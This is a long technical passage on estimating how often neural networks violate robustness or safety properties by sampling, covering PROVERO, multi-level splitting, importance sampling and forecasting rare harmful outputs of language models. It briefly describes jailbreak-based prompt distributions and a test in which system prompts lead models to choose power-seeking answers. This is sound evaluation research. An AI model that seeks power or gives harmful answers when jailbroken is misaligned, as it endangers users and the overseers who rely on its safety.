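The experiments covered 33 networks for handwritten digits and five for ImageNet photographs, the largest with about 50 million hidden units. They compared PROVERO with ERAN, a leading verifier at the time. PROVERO reached a verdict in more than 95% of the digit cases and more than 98% of the ImageNet cases. On the digit networks, ERAN left more than half of the images undecided at L∞ radii above 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. It ran out of time on all five ImageNet networks. PROVERO reached a verdict in over 95% of the cases that ERAN left undecided, but its task was easier, because it can answer "yes" for a region where one input in 10,000 fails, which ERAN could never prove robust.

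The ImageNet results also cover much weaker noise than the radii suggest. The largest radius was 14/255 in straight-line distance. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a random perturbation of that length changes each value by only about 0.04 of a brightness step. Rounding the image back to whole brightness steps would erase nearly all of it. The tests show that sampling is practical on large networks, but they are little evidence of how robust those networks are to noise that a camera would record.

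PROVERO also works for networks whose computation is random, such as PixelDP, which adds noise internally and computes a certified radius for each image. At five times that radius, PROVERO returned "yes" with θ and η both set to 1%. Baluta and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1% of inputs violate the property, but their guarantee supports only a limit of 2%.

PROVERO can be used to compare networks by searching for the largest radius at which it still returns "yes", called the adversarial hardness. On 25 images per network, adversarial hardness had an average correlation of 0.86 with the smallest perturbation at which a standard attack (PGD) succeeded. The two measures therefore rank images similarly, though the distances can differ greatly.

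On the ImageNet networks, each sample took about 0.003 seconds. Showing with 99% confidence that the violation probability is below one in a million requires 4.6 million samples with no violations, which would take almost four hours per image. Each tenfold reduction in that bound multiplies the time by ten.

### The test for ε-weakened robustness

Huang and colleagues use a single test with a fixed maximum number of samples to decide whether the violating share is below ε. The user sets β, the chance of accepting a network that misses this requirement, and α, the chance of rejecting one whose violating share is at most ε'. The value ε' is half a percentage point below ε, or close to zero when ε is very small. The gap is necessary because no test of reasonable size could distinguish shares just above ε from shares just below it.

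The test accepts the network if the share of samples with an acceptable label is at least

c = (1 - ε) + z · s / √N,

where N is the number of samples, z is the normal quantile for β (3.09 for β = 0.001), and s is the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no outcome. The second term is the safety margin that keeps false acceptances rare. The correct value of s is √(ε(1 - ε)), but the 2021 preprint uses ε(1 - ε), without the square root. For ε = 1%, this makes the margin ten times too small for a given N. The same mistake affects the formula for N.

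The table shows the consequences when α and β are both 0.1%, the preprint's default. The third column gives the actual chance that a network passes when its violating share is exactly ε.

| Tolerance ε | Samples by the preprint's formula | Chance of passing at exactly ε | Samples with the correct standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,991 | 46% | about 10,200 |
| 1% | 891 | 33% | about 11,000 |
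| 10% | 11,829 | 18% | about 134,000 |
| 20% | 38,379 | 11% | about 242,000 |

For ε = 1%, the published test accepts the network if at most seven of 891 samples violate the property. If the true violation rate were 1%, nearly nine samples would violate it on average, so seven or fewer would not be unusual.

The running times suggest that the experiments used the same formula. On the image classifier ResNet18, the test took 3.34, 0.30, 4.05 and 12.89 seconds for the four tolerances, roughly in proportion to the values in the second column. With the correct formula, the first two times should have been nearly equal. Huang and colleagues published the work at the software-testing conference ISSTA in 2022. Anyone using the test should check the formula in the version and code they rely on.

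To find the largest acceptable radius, Huang and colleagues' tool repeats the test in a binary search. It tries a radius halfway between the largest accepted and the smallest rejected one, then continues in the upper or lower half. (The preprint's formula for the midpoint subtracts the two radii instead of adding them, presumably a misprint.) The search works only if the violating share never falls as the radius grows. Huang and colleagues say this usually holds but nobody has proved it, and the earlier two-input example is a counterexample.

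A search appears to take about a dozen tests, judging by the running times, and each test uses the full α and β. Even with the correct formula, the chance of at least one false acceptance during a search could reach about 1.2%, twelve times the stated β.

On CIFAR-10, ERAN could certify most regions for one small network only at radii below two brightness steps. With a tolerance of 0.1%, 70% of the regions passed at a radius of 18.49. For ResNet18 and a tolerance of 1%, the average largest radius was 59.47. These radii are probably reasonable estimates, because the violating share rises steeply with the radius, so a small error in the acceptance limit changes them little. But they lack the 99.9% confidence that the preprint claims for each test. For DenseNet121, the average radius falls from 64.31 to 61.75 when the tolerance rises from 15% to 20%, which is impossible if the images are the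 same throughout, because a higher tolerance can only extend the radius.

The test also works on regions around images that the network misclassifies, where an ordinary certificate for the true label is impossible. For RegNetX, about 4% of these images lie in regions of radius 52.86 where more than 99% of inputs get the right label.

### Using the smallest margin

A yes-or-no test records only whether each sample violated the property. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, also record by how much the original label's score beats a rival's. Their method draws

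N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + 1)

samples and takes the smallest margin among them. At confidence 1 - δ, at least a share 1 - ε of all inputs have a margin no smaller than that. If the smallest margin is zero or more, the violation probability is at most ε.

For ε = 0.1% and δ = 0.00001, the formula requires 25,026 samples. The earlier calculation for clean samples also applies here and gives 11,508. If less than a fraction 1 - ε of inputs have a margin at least as large as the smallest one sampled, then every sample missed the worst fraction ε of inputs, which happens with probability at most (1 - ε)ᴺ. In the two-input example, an assessor who draws 2,995 samples can therefore be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of inputs give an output above the highest one sampled.

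Anderson and Sojoudi also search for the largest acceptable radius, drawing new samples at each step. On digit classifiers with ReLUs, their radii were 7 to 44 times as large as those from PROVEN. PROVEN's linear bounds become loose in deep networks but are exact on linear classifiers, where the two methods gave similar radii. PROVEN's limits are certain, whereas Anderson and Sojoudi's radii hold only at a given confidence level.

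The experiments used only one randomly chosen rival label per image, so the radii don't guarantee that the label stays the same. Taking the smallest margin over all rivals for each sample would fix this without running the network again.

Anderson and Sojoudi's *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* covers networks with other kinds of output. It uses samples to find a set that contains at least a share 1 - ε of the outputs. If the whole set is safe, the network meets the requirement. Finding the smallest such set and then checking its safety can fail even when every sampled output is safe, because part of the set may extend past the safety limit. The method therefore chooses the set whose least safe point is as safe as possible, with an adjustable preference for small sets.

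### Sampling what a verifier leaves undecided

Sampling inside a certified region adds no information, because the certificate already proves that the property holds there. In the two-input example, violations make up 7.14% of the area outside the certified square, compared with 3.125% of the whole region. An assessor can sample only the outside area, then multiply the measured violation rate by 0.4375, that area's share of the whole region. This takes 2.4 times fewer samples than sampling the whole region to the same precision.

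The general formula is

P(violation) = v + w · q,

where v is the probability of the part that a verifier has proved to violate the property, w is the probability of the undecided part, and q is the violating share within the undecided part. Only q needs sampling. Its error counts for less because the formula multiplies it by w.

After three rounds of splitting the two-input example, v is 1.5625%, w is 3.125% and q is one half. Sampling from the whole square gives k/n a variance of p(1 - p)/n, or 0.0303/n. Sampling from the undecided part gives a variance of w²q(1 - q)/n, or 0.000244/n, which is 124 times smaller. Estimating p to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 940 samples from the undecided part, or about 116,000 from the whole square.

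The same combination would help with the ACAS Xu networks. After one minute on network 4,3, PV had left 1.65% of the region undecided. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 samples from the undecided boxes would give an interval 0.14 percentage points wide at 95% confidence. PV alone had an interval 0.63 points wide after an hour, though that interval holds with certainty. Sampling the whole region would take about 110,000 runs to reach a width of 0.14 points. Those runs are still quick on such a small network, so the combination matters most when each run is slow.

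A single certified box gives almost no gain in high dimensions, because it fills so little of the region that uniform samples almost never land in it. Splitting the region helps only if a verifier can decide the property on a substantial share of it.

Choosing a different input distribution can restore the gain. If the assessor first draws the perturbation size uniformly between 0 and 8/255, a certificate at radius 2/255 covers a quarter of all samples, however many pixels the image has.

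### Sampling prompts for language models

The same statistics apply to language model prompts, but the assessor has to construct a distribution of prompts. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model responds without bias to a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. Each sample adds the same random prefix to every prompt in the set. The prefixes are random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts meant to get around a model's safeguards), or jailbreaks altered in the model's internal numerical representation.

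A separate program then checks whether the responses differ in meaning. *Lumos* (2025) writes such sampling procedures as step-by-step programs and extends them to conversations with several turns. It describes the checking program as a text classifier. The resulting bounds apply to the classifier's labels, so if it mislabels 5% of the samples, the estimate can be off by five percentage points, and drawing more prompts won't correct the error.

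Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026), in *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, generate questions from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, and draw each prompt from a connected part of a graph. A related study, *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, bounds the probability of a correct answer for Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models that are now several generations old. It finds that this probability rises with the number of parameters.

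*BEAVER* (2025) uses sampling only to choose prompts, 300 per task. For each prompt, it computes guaranteed bounds and uses them to determine whether the prompt counts as risky at a chosen threshold. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of prompts in a distribution of adversarial contexts designed to test privacy were risky for each of five models. With 300 samples, that lower limit corresponds to about 47% or 48% risky prompts in the sample.

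A sample of 300 prompts can show that a problem is common, but not that it is rare. Even if none of them had been risky, the 95% upper limit on the risky share would have been 1%. The 42% was measured on the test's mix of adversarial contexts, and the share among prompts from real users could be very different.

### Errors to look for

Repeating a failed test weakens its guarantee. Suppose the violation probability is exactly 0.1%. A batch of 2,995 samples has a 5% chance of containing no violations, so an assessor who draws a fresh batch after every failure has a 23% chance of passing within five attempts. Drawing more samples until the result looks good has a similar effect. Stopping early is safe if the plan accounts for it, as PROVERO's does by dividing δ. It is also safe if the remaining samples can't change the verdict, and Huang and colleagues' test stops early only in this case.

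Choosing the threshold or property after seeing the data is harder to spot in a report. If an assessor adds "truck" to the acceptable labels because most failures in the sample were cars labelled as trucks, the confidence level no longer applies to that sample. The assessor needs fresh samples to test the new property. Anderson and Sojoudi's smallest margin also comes from the data, but by a rule fixed in advance, and the formula for N accounts for that.

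Running many tests at the same confidence level makes some wrong results likely. Baluta and colleagues tested 36,971 cases with δ = 0.01, so their guarantee allows about 370 wrong answers on average. These errors have little effect on an overall percentage, but they matter to anyone who relies on the results for individual images. Dividing δ by the number of tests would give 99% confidence that every answer is right. For a test based on clean samples, this takes only about 3.3 times as many samples, since the number grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. If the limits for the five language models in *BEAVER* each hold at 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all five are right is only 75%. When *C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies a set of configurations for safe text generation, it controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability that at least one certified configuration exceeds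 the risk limit.

The samples must also be independent. Some networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages. If an assessor leaves it in training mode, the averages come from the current batch, so each output depends on the other samples in the batch, and the formulas above no longer apply.

Noise often pushes a pixel outside its allowed range, and many programs then clip it to the nearest allowed value, which changes the input distribution. In the two-input example, a square centred on (0.7, 0.7) with half-width 0.6 gives draws between 0.1 and 1.3 for each input, but the largest allowed input is 1. The violation probability is 15.4% if the assessor discards invalid draws and tries again, and 35.8% if the program clips them to 1, because clipping puts a quarter of the draws for each input exactly at 1. In images of handwritten digits, where most of the background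 is pure black, clipping uniform noise leaves about half of the background pixels unchanged. Clipping is appropriate if the real sensor also saturates at the ends of its range. Otherwise the assessor should redraw the invalid values. In either case, the report should state which method produced the figure.

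## Estimating very rare violations

A million cameras that each process 30 images a second would encounter a one-in-a-billion failure about every 33 seconds. Plain sampling is a poor way to measure such a low rate. Estimating a small violation probability p to within about 10% takes around 100 violations, which requires about 100/p random inputs. For one in a billion, that is 100 billion runs, or almost ten years at the 0.003 seconds per run that PROVERO needed on ImageNet networks. A much smaller sample usually contains no violations. It can still give an upper limit on p, but it can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

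Methods for rare events either record how close each input came to a violation or draw more inputs from places where violations are likely.

### Multi-level splitting

Webb and colleagues modified adaptive multi-level splitting for neural networks. The method, which grew out of a 1951 technique for simulating particles, replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to a violation, and the function s(x) introduced earlier does this.

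Suppose the limit in the two-input example is 1.98 instead of 1.5. The violating triangle then has two sides of length 0.02 and covers 0.00005 of the square. A plain sample of 10,000 inputs contains 0.5 violations on average, and 61% of such samples contain none.

Splitting also starts with 10,000 random inputs. It keeps the tenth with the highest outputs, which are about 1.106 or more. This sets the first level at about 1.106, and the probability of reaching it is 0.1. The algorithm then draws 10,000 times with replacement from these 1,000 inputs, which gives about ten copies of each. It moves every copy at random, without letting the output drop below the first level, until the copies have spread out. These are now 10,000 new samples from the part of the square where the output is at least 1.106, and the procedure repeats from there.

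| Round | Output at least | Share of samples that pass | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.106 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.717 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.911 | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 1.972 | 10% | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1.980 | 50% | 0.00005 |

In the fifth round, the highest tenth would lie above the limit, so the algorithm uses the limit itself as the last level. Half of the samples pass. The estimate is the product of the five shares, because

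P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L1) · P(s ≥ L2 | s ≥ L1) · ... · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L(K-1)),

where L1, L2 and so on are the levels, K is their number, and the vertical bar means "given that". About 5,000 violating inputs come out as a by-product.

The random movement is a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the current position. Webb and colleagues use the Metropolis-Hastings rule, which proposes a small random change and accepts or rejects it. With a uniform input distribution, the rule accepts any proposal that stays inside the region and above the current level. At level 1.717, for example, the input (0.9, 0.85) can move to (0.95, 0.8), where the output is still 1.75. It can't move to (0.8, 0.9), where the output is 1.70, or to (1.02, 0.8), which is outside the square. With other distributions, the rule also rejects some moves towards less likely inputs. The algorithm adjusts the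 step size to accept about 23% of proposals.

Without these moves, the second round would select the best 100 of the original inputs, the third the best ten and the fourth the best one. The method would gain no information beyond the plain sample it started with.

If the moves spread the copies perfectly, the relative variance of the estimate is roughly the sum of (1 - P)/(N · P) over all rounds, where N is the number of samples and P is the share that passes. In the example this is 37/10,000, a typical error of 6%. But with 1,000 moves per sample, as in Webb and colleagues' first experiment, the four rounds of moves take about 40 million runs of the network, while plain sampling would reach the same precision with 5.4 million. By the same calculation, splitting starts to need fewer runs than plain sampling at a violation probability of around one in 200,000, and at one in a billion it needs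 about 1,500 times fewer. The example has only two inputs and so needs far fewer than 1,000 moves per sample, which means splitting would start to need fewer runs at a higher violation probability.

If no input violates the property, the levels never reach the limit. With a limit of 2.1, for example, they would approach 2, the largest possible output, and the run would never end. Webb and colleagues therefore set a threshold, P_min, and return zero once the running estimate falls below it. The estimate can only shrink, so continuing could not raise it above P_min again. With P_min at 10^-12, the run with a limit of 2.1 stops after 13 rounds.

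### The first tests on neural networks

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a network small enough for a verifier to check. The network takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Its benchmark includes 500 properties, and verifiers had already shown that 172 of them can be violated. Splitting found a counterexample to each of the 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion inputs per property missed eight. The earlier rule for clean samples implies that the violation probability for each of those eight is probably below about 3 in 10 billion.

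Both methods returned zero for the other 328 properties, as they had to, because those properties have no counterexamples. A typical splitting run took about three seconds and a plain sampling run about three minutes. The paper reports that splitting was several orders of magnitude faster for common violations, but that is because plain sampling used 10 billion inputs in every case. When more than a tenth of the inputs violate the property, splitting stops after one round and is identical to plain sampling with 10,000 inputs.

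In theory, keeping a larger share of the samples in each round reduces the variance, but in the tests, keeping a quarter or a half instead of a tenth biased the estimates for the rarer violations. Keeping more samples requires more rounds, which give imperfect moves more chances to distort the samples. The number of moves had little effect when the method kept a tenth, but a large effect when it kept more. Raising the number of samples from 1,000 to 100,000 made no visible difference.

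Images have many more inputs, so the samples need more moves to spread out. On a small network for handwritten digits, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values and needed more moves for similar accuracy, and the tests used up to 2,000. With a larger CIFAR-100 network of about two million parameters, only 300 samples fit in memory. Runs on this network took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for plain sampling with five million samples.

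Splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever both gave an estimate. Estimates for the rarest violations could not be checked this way, because plain sampling found none. The plots also use a logarithmic scale, on which large relative errors look small. With 300 samples and a true probability of 10^-20, the ideal formula above gives a typical error of about a factor of two. That is accurate enough to tell 10^-20 from 10^-10, but not to compare two networks whose probabilities differ by 50%.

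### Splitting and certificates during robust training

Webb and colleagues also tracked a digit classifier during training designed to make it certifiable. They trained the network for 100 ordinary passes through the data, then for another 100 with a method by Wong and Kolter (2018) that lowers a bound on the worst loss within a perturbation region. The radius of that region rose to 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. At intervals, Webb and colleagues measured the violation probability for 50 test images at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

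The network was trained to be robust at radius 0.1, where it was already robust on most images before this training began. The training also improved robustness at 0.2, but at 0.3 robustness began to fall after about 20 passes. Certificates alone would not have shown this, because computing them for 0.2 and 0.3 needed more memory than the graphics card had. Even at 0.1, computing them became feasible only after 32 passes.

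The share of images with a certificate is a lower bound on the share that are robust, and the share for which splitting returns zero is an upper bound. This is because splitting always returns zero for a robust image, but may also return zero for an image with counterexamples. The upper bound holds even if the moves work badly.

Webb and colleagues add that lowering P_min makes the upper bound as tight as desired, and that an estimate of zero means the violation probability is below P_min. Both claims depend on the moves working well. They set the threshold at e^-250, or about 10^-109, which takes 109 rounds to reach if each round keeps a tenth of the samples. No camera will produce an event that rare by chance. A threshold this low makes sense when the estimate is used in place of a verifier, but for random noise, a threshold based on the expected number of uses is enough and saves most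 of the rounds.

### Gradients and cheaper approximations

Random proposals waste many runs, especially when the network has thousands of inputs. Webb and colleagues suggested replacing them with moves that follow a gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Their own version only needs to run the network, while a white-box method can compute gradients because it has access to the network's weights. Tit and colleagues worked on the same estimation problem in 2021. Their 2023 paper provides more efficient white-box estimators, according to Wang and colleagues.

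One standard gradient-based move is the Langevin step:

x' = x + h · ∇log p(x) + √(2h) · ξ,

where h is the step size, ∇log p(x) points towards likelier inputs, and ξ is Gaussian noise. The Metropolis-Hastings rule then accepts or rejects x'. A uniform distribution has no likelier direction, so inside the box-shaped regions of the early tests this step would be an ordinary random walk. To help there, the move would also have to use the gradient of the score.

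Splitting takes too much computation to repeat for thousands of images. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses it only to calibrate a faster estimate. The faster method runs the network on some random perturbations of each image, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the score s, and assumes that s is normally distributed. The violation probability is then the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds -μ/σ. The justification is that a small perturbation changes the score by a sum of many small, independent pixel effects, which is approximately normal. The approximation improved as the radius shrank.

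The two-input example shows why calibration is necessary. Its output has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.456. For a limit of 1.5, the normal formula gives a violation probability of 1.4%, less than half the true value. For a limit of 1.98, it gives 0.06%, twelve times too high. For a limit of 2.1, it gives 0.02%, although no violation exists. Two inputs are too few for the normal approximation to work well, but it can also be inaccurate for large networks, because it can fit typical scores well and still fit the tail poorly.

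### Rare outputs of language models

Importance sampling, an alternative to splitting, draws inputs from a distribution q in which violations are more common and weights each violation by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. In the two-input example with a limit of 1.98, q could be uniform on the small square where both inputs exceed 0.9. That square holds 0.25% of the original probability, so each violation counts as 0.0025. Since 2% of the draws violate the property, the average is 0.00005. With 10,000 draws there are about 200 violations, for a typical error of 7%.

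The estimate is correct on average only if q gives some probability to every violation. Markov's inequality then implies, as it did for CountingProVe, that with 95% confidence the violation probability is at least one twentieth of the estimate. A safety case needs an upper bound, which correctness on average doesn't give because the draws may have missed most of the violations.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this approach on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They drew random texts of 21 to 34 tokens (words or word fragments) from eight distributions, based for example on English words or fragments of Python code, choosing each token independently. The goal was to estimate the probability that the model would give a particular target token the highest score as the next token. For each distribution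 and model, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random texts to obtain reference values, then picked 256 targets with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimator could run the model only 65,536 times.

Two of the four estimators use importance sampling. One adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately, using gradients to favour tokens that raise the target's score. The other uses the Metropolis-Hastings rule to replace one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score.

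The other two estimators extrapolate from a sample of runs instead of looking for texts that produce the target. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the model's final activations, the internal numbers it uses to compute the token scores. It splits each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first part with every second part. The 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, and the estimate is the share of these that produce the target. The last estimator fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

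Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD. The one that treats positions separately was better on the smaller models, and the one that moves through texts was better on the larger ones. The normal fit was barely better than giving the same estimate every time.

Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop methods that don't search. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be infeasible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling returns zero, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate immediately. However, that estimate depends on an assumption about the model. QLD, for instance, assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent, which may not be true. These methods also don't produce a counterexample, and their estimates may be positive when no violation exists, as with the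 normal formula at a limit of 2.1.

### How to score an estimate

The ranking above depends on how the test measures error. Wu and Hilton score an estimate e of a true probability p by

p/e - ln(p/e) - 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Many of the estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first transformed each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. Someone assessing a real model doesn't have those true probabilities, so they can't make this correction.

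Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the correction. Their measure is

∫ (t - p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = e,

with a weight for each target so that rare and less rare ones count about equally. The small constant ε keeps the cost of a zero estimate finite. With α = 1.5, a tenfold error costs about the same in either direction. With α = 2 and no ε, the formula is the same as Wu and Hilton's.

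Parulekar and Liu also applied splitting to language models. Text can't be changed in small steps, so their method changes the final activations instead. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to activations from random texts, uses the target token's margin over the highest-scoring other token as the score, and spreads the copies with Langevin steps. These steps follow the fitted distribution's gradient, which pulls the samples back towards typical activations, while the rising levels push them towards the target. In tuning, configurations with a normal distribution had a median loss about five times that of matching configurations with a heavy-tailed one. The best random-walk configurations had about twice the loss of the best Langevin ones, even with twice as many steps.

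With α = 1.5, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the measure penalises underestimates more, so QLD did best because it tends to overestimate. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets. An assessor who mainly wants to avoid underestimating a risk might prefer QLD, but its overestimates grow as the event gets rarer, so they are not a fixed safety margin.

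Single estimates were unreliable under either measure. The standard deviation of the errors across targets was 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or a factor of between 4 and more than 1,000. Error in the reference values explains little of this variation, although at 10^-9 they rest on only about four hits and have a standard error of 48%. Some of the new method's worst underestimates, particularly for texts made of hexadecimal characters, came from a poor fit in the tails of the activation distribution. The method may also sample activations that no text can produce. Parulekar and Liu state that it is not a formal safety certification, and nobody has tested it on models of current size.

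Parulekar and Liu mention two other approaches from 2026. Dorman and colleagues use Markov chains that move through whole responses instead of activations. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues calculate output probabilities without sampling, but only for wide networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs.

### Rare answers to a fixed question

A chatbot usually picks its words at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the answer to a given question is harmful. The paper tests five small open models on 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to get around the safeguards. When each model gave its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully to 1.6% of the requests and Phi-4 to 1.0%. With 10,000 random answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least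 one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Phi-4 to 27.1%.

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a small error rate in the judge can distort the estimate of a rare event. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, and each request was sampled 10,000 times, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of perfectly safe requests. Estimating a rate near 10^-4 therefore requires a judge with a false alarm rate well below 10^-4, or a person to check the flagged answers.

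Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They draw answers from a modified version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. The modified version must be able to produce every answer the original can. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 10^-4. The comparison can't extend to much lower probabilities, because even at 10^-4, 10,000 plain samples contain only one harmful answer on average.

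Even harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about another, and the assessor needs a way to generalize from single requests to a whole population of them.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test queries to forecast how a language model will behave on many more. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities.

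Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, and for one of the three types of tail that the theory allows,

-log(-log Q(n)) = -(log n + b)/a

for large n. (The paper's version has the wrong sign in front of b.) Jones and colleagues fit the constants a and b to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. In practice, the formula means that -log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 reaches 10^-6 and one in 1,000 reaches 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 0.2% for one query in 10,000, 1.7% for one in 100,000 and 6.5% for one in a million.

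Most of the tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 queries. The method used 100 to 1,000 of them to make a forecast, and the rest were available to check it. In a second set of tests, the queries were system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The unwanted behaviour was choosing a multiple-choice answer such as seeking power. The baseline assumed that -log of the elicitation probability has a log-normal distribution, and fitted this distribution to all the test queries instead of the top ten. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

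| Forecast quantity | Extreme-value forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the new queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to the unwanted choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

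The extreme-value forecasts are clearly better than the baseline, but their average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

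Many of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run to compute but leaves out every other wording. In a smaller test that sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword, the average error for the highest probability was only 0.17 powers of ten. Angell and colleagues replace such stand-ins with their own estimates and also use extreme value theory to predict the risk from new queries.

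Jones and colleagues hope to use the forecasts for deployments with billions of queries, but they tested them on at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. A fit to ten values depends heavily on which queries are in the test set. If the test set contains none of the riskiest kind, the fitted line describes the tail of the less risky queries instead.

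### How rare-event estimates go wrong

The most common problem with splitting is that the copies don't spread out, so the samples in later rounds descend from a few early ones and represent only their surroundings. The assessor can keep doubling the number of moves and repeating the run until the estimate stops changing. The assessor can also test the method on an easier version of the problem, with a larger radius or a lower limit, where plain sampling can confirm the result.

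Isolated pockets of violations are harder to detect. Suppose the limit in the two-input example is 1.9999, so the violating triangle has a probability of 1.25 in a billion. Suppose also that the output has a steep spike above a square with sides of 0.002, in the quarter where both inputs are negative. The spike has a probability of one in a million, about 800 times that of the triangle. A starting sample of 10,000 inputs misses it 99% of the time. All the survivors of the first round are then in the opposite quarter, and small moves can't carry them across the region of low output in between. If splitting is run 30 times, as Webb and colleagues did for their error bars, there is a 74% chance that every run misses the spike, and the runs would then agree closely on the wrong answer. A plain sample of ten million inputs would hit the spike about ten times, so a large plain sample is worth running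 alongside splitting.

A score can also fail to guide the search towards the violations. Suppose the network outputs ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1.9) and the limit is 0.08. The violating inputs are the same as for the original network with a limit of 1.98, but the output is now zero on 99.875% of the square. The sample that marks the top tenth has an output of zero, so the first level is zero, every sample passes, and the estimate stays at 1. The published algorithm would repeat this round forever. Using the value before the ReLU as the score solves the problem. For classifiers, raw label scores are safer than probabilities that have been rounded to 0 or 1.

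An estimate can be zero even when violations exist. In the original two-input example, with P_min at 10^-12, the estimate is zero for a limit of 1.9999999, which can be violated, as well as for a limit of 2.1, which cannot. Plain sampling gave zero for eight collision properties that can be violated, and importance sampling gave zero for language model outputs that do occur. An assessor who gets a zero should report which method produced it, where the method stopped, and what upper limit on the probability of a violation a plain sample guarantees.

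## Summarising a whole model and comparing models

Each method so far gives a figure for one input and its perturbation region. Approving a network or choosing between two usually requires a figure for the whole model, obtained by combining the results for many inputs. Two reasonable ways of combining the same results can rank the networks in opposite orders.

### Averages, thresholds and the worst input

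Downing and colleagues compare two of their Parkinson's networks. Network A has one hidden layer of 60 neurons, and network B has two hidden layers of 15 neurons each.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.21% | 89.47% |
| Average probabilistic robustness over 11 regions | 0.904 | 0.954 |
| Lowest robustness among them | 0.427 | 0.749 |
| Robustness in one selected region | 0.989 | 0.749 |

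B has the better average and the better minimum. The last row is the region mentioned earlier, where A misclassifies 12 of 1,089 inputs and B misclassifies 273. This appears to be B's worst region, since B's figure there matches its minimum. Downing and colleagues don't choose between the models, because a buyer might care more about one important patient than about the average.

Eleven regions are too few to settle which network is better on average. Each network's worst region accounts for about half of its average violation rate. The averages differ by only 0.05, and the standard error of that difference, calculated from the published figures, is at least 0.038.

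An average also doesn't show how the violations are spread across inputs. Suppose two image classifiers both have an average robustness of 99%. One fails on 1% of the perturbations of each image, while the other fails on every perturbation of one image in 100. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* distinguishes such cases by measuring the share of inputs whose violation probability is at most a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, the classifiers score 100% and 99%. With a tolerance of 0.5%, they score 0% and 99%, so which one scores higher depends on the tolerance.

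A plot can show, for every tolerance, the share of inputs whose violation probability does not exceed it, which avoids having to pick one tolerance. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* calls this plot the cumulative robustness curve. The other summaries can all be read from it. The average violation probability is the area above the curve, the worst input's violation probability is the tolerance at which the curve reaches 100%, and a quantile is the tolerance at which it reaches a chosen share, such as 95%.

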